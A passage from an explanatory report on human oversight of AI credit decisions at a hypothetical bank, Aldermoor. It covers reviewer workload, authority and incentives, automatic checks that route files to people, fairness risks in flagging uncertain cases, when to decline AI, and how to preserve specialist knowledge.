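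In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the studies might explain this. Aldermoor could let the model estimate the default risk and ask officers only to verify the inputs and look for facts the model doesn't have, which they can do better than the AI.

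### Time, authority and incentive

Some failures will persist whatever people learn. If the alert analyst needs five minutes to find a payment that contradicts the AI's reasoning, she can properly check only 90 of her 200 alerts in a working day. A test that allows five minutes per alert will show that she is competent, but she will keep missing contradictions at work until the bank cuts her caseload.

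Someone can be formally responsible for a decision without having authority over it. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, argues that people should not be liable for automated decisions unless they have the means to influence them. Officers who may override a score but not delay a loan while they investigate have little real influence. Aldermoor should record each officer's workload, the information on her screen and her actual powers alongside her test score, so that nobody can later treat the score as proof that a mistake was entirely her fault.

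*Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Suppose an Aldermoor officer earns a bonus for finishing files quickly. Questioning a recommendation takes her half an hour, requires a written explanation and annoys the broker. If she accepts a wrong one, probably nothing happens for a year, and then the default looks like bad luck. It therefore makes sense for her to accept recommendations even when doing so is bad for the bank.

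Aldermoor could ask for one sentence of evidence with every decision, including approvals, and exclude time spent on challenges from its speed targets. Paying officers for each override would be a mistake, since B would earn the most. Any bonus for oversight should depend on both hits and false alarms.

### Changing the system instead

The pattern of test results often shows which remedy to try:

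| Pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Some officers find a fault and others miss it | Train the others and retest them |
| Officers find it in tests but miss it in their real queue | Change their workload, authority or incentives |
| Almost nobody finds it, even with plenty of time | Change the screen or repair the system |
| A simple rule would find it every time | Add an automatic check |
| Nobody can find or repair it, and the harm is serious | Don't use AI for this decision |

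The printing firm's 15-month accounts belong in the fourth row. A few lines of code can read the accounting period and stop the file if it isn't 12 months, and the check won't become less reliable with repetition. Training twenty people to look for this error makes little sense.

A bank can also use automatic checks to choose which files people read. Suppose a rule compares the extracted sales with a year of customer payments and flags 300 of Aldermoor's 6,000 files. If these contain 90 of the year's 120 wrong recommendations, 30% of the flagged files have a wrong recommendation. With *K* at €1,500, A's reviews of the flagged files are worth about €1.4 million a year, compared with €0.8 million if officers like her read everything, because reviewing unflagged files loses money. The other 30 errors would go through unseen, so officers should still read a random sample of unflagged files to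 find out what the rule misses.

Sending only doubtful cases to people can also disadvantage protected groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses lending systems that flag uncertain predictions for a human lender. In the most troubling scenario, the model's prediction favours approval but the lender refuses. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, that group is worse off than if the model had decided alone. Aldermoor would have to compare refusals of flagged files between groups, and flag files for a reason that an officer can investigate, such as a mismatch in sales.

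Sometimes a bank shouldn't use AI. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, but tests showed that it didn't consistently outperform the existing model. The new model was also harder to assess, and its training data weren't representative of what it would face in use. The bank postponed it and kept the old model. The draft also allows for a bank to turn down a supplier's system if no additional control can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

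Green suggests that a trustworthy algorithm can mostly decide alone when the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. For Aldermoor, small loans to firms with long, clean records might come close to the first case, and a loan to a new firm without accounts to the second. Most of its loans fall in between, where Green would want evidence that combining human judgment with the algorithm works.

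### Knowledge that few people hold

A bank with excellent overseers can still face a serious problem if one of them resigns. Vedanthi and Moorthy point out that when a specialist leaves, the bank becomes less able to understand the technology that remains. They recommend documentation, cross-training and moving staff between jobs, much as banks keep spare capacity for critical computer systems.

Test results show where this risk is greatest. For each failure on its list, Aldermoor can count the people who have shown they can find it. Seventeen officers may have caught a misread payout, but only the validator has shown she can find weaknesses in the credit model. A deputy could validate an old version of the model without her help, and the two could then compare results. If the deputy misses the problem with variable-rate debt, the bank learns this while the validator is still there to explain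 it.

Written records preserve some of what she knows. A useful entry in the case library that Vedanthi and Moorthy propose would record the system's version, what the person expected, checked and decided, and what would have changed her mind. The library should include cases where the person agreed with the AI after real doubt, because overrides alone would teach new staff that the AI is usually wrong. When the bank learns the outcome of a case, it should add that separately, so that nobody rewrites the original reasoning to fit.

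Vedanthi and Moorthy also suggest that succession planning should cover a person's knowledge and judgement as well as her replacement. This matters as much for lenders as for specialists. Aldermoor's best officer knows what a joinery firm normally earns because she spent years reading accounts before the credit model arrived. A trainee who has always seen the model's recommendation first may never develop that sense, and a case library alone can't teach it. Aldermoor could have each trainee decide 30 files a year before seeing the model's answer. At an hour each, this would cost about €2,400 per trainee, and in ten years the bank would still have people who can tell when a sales figure looks wrong.
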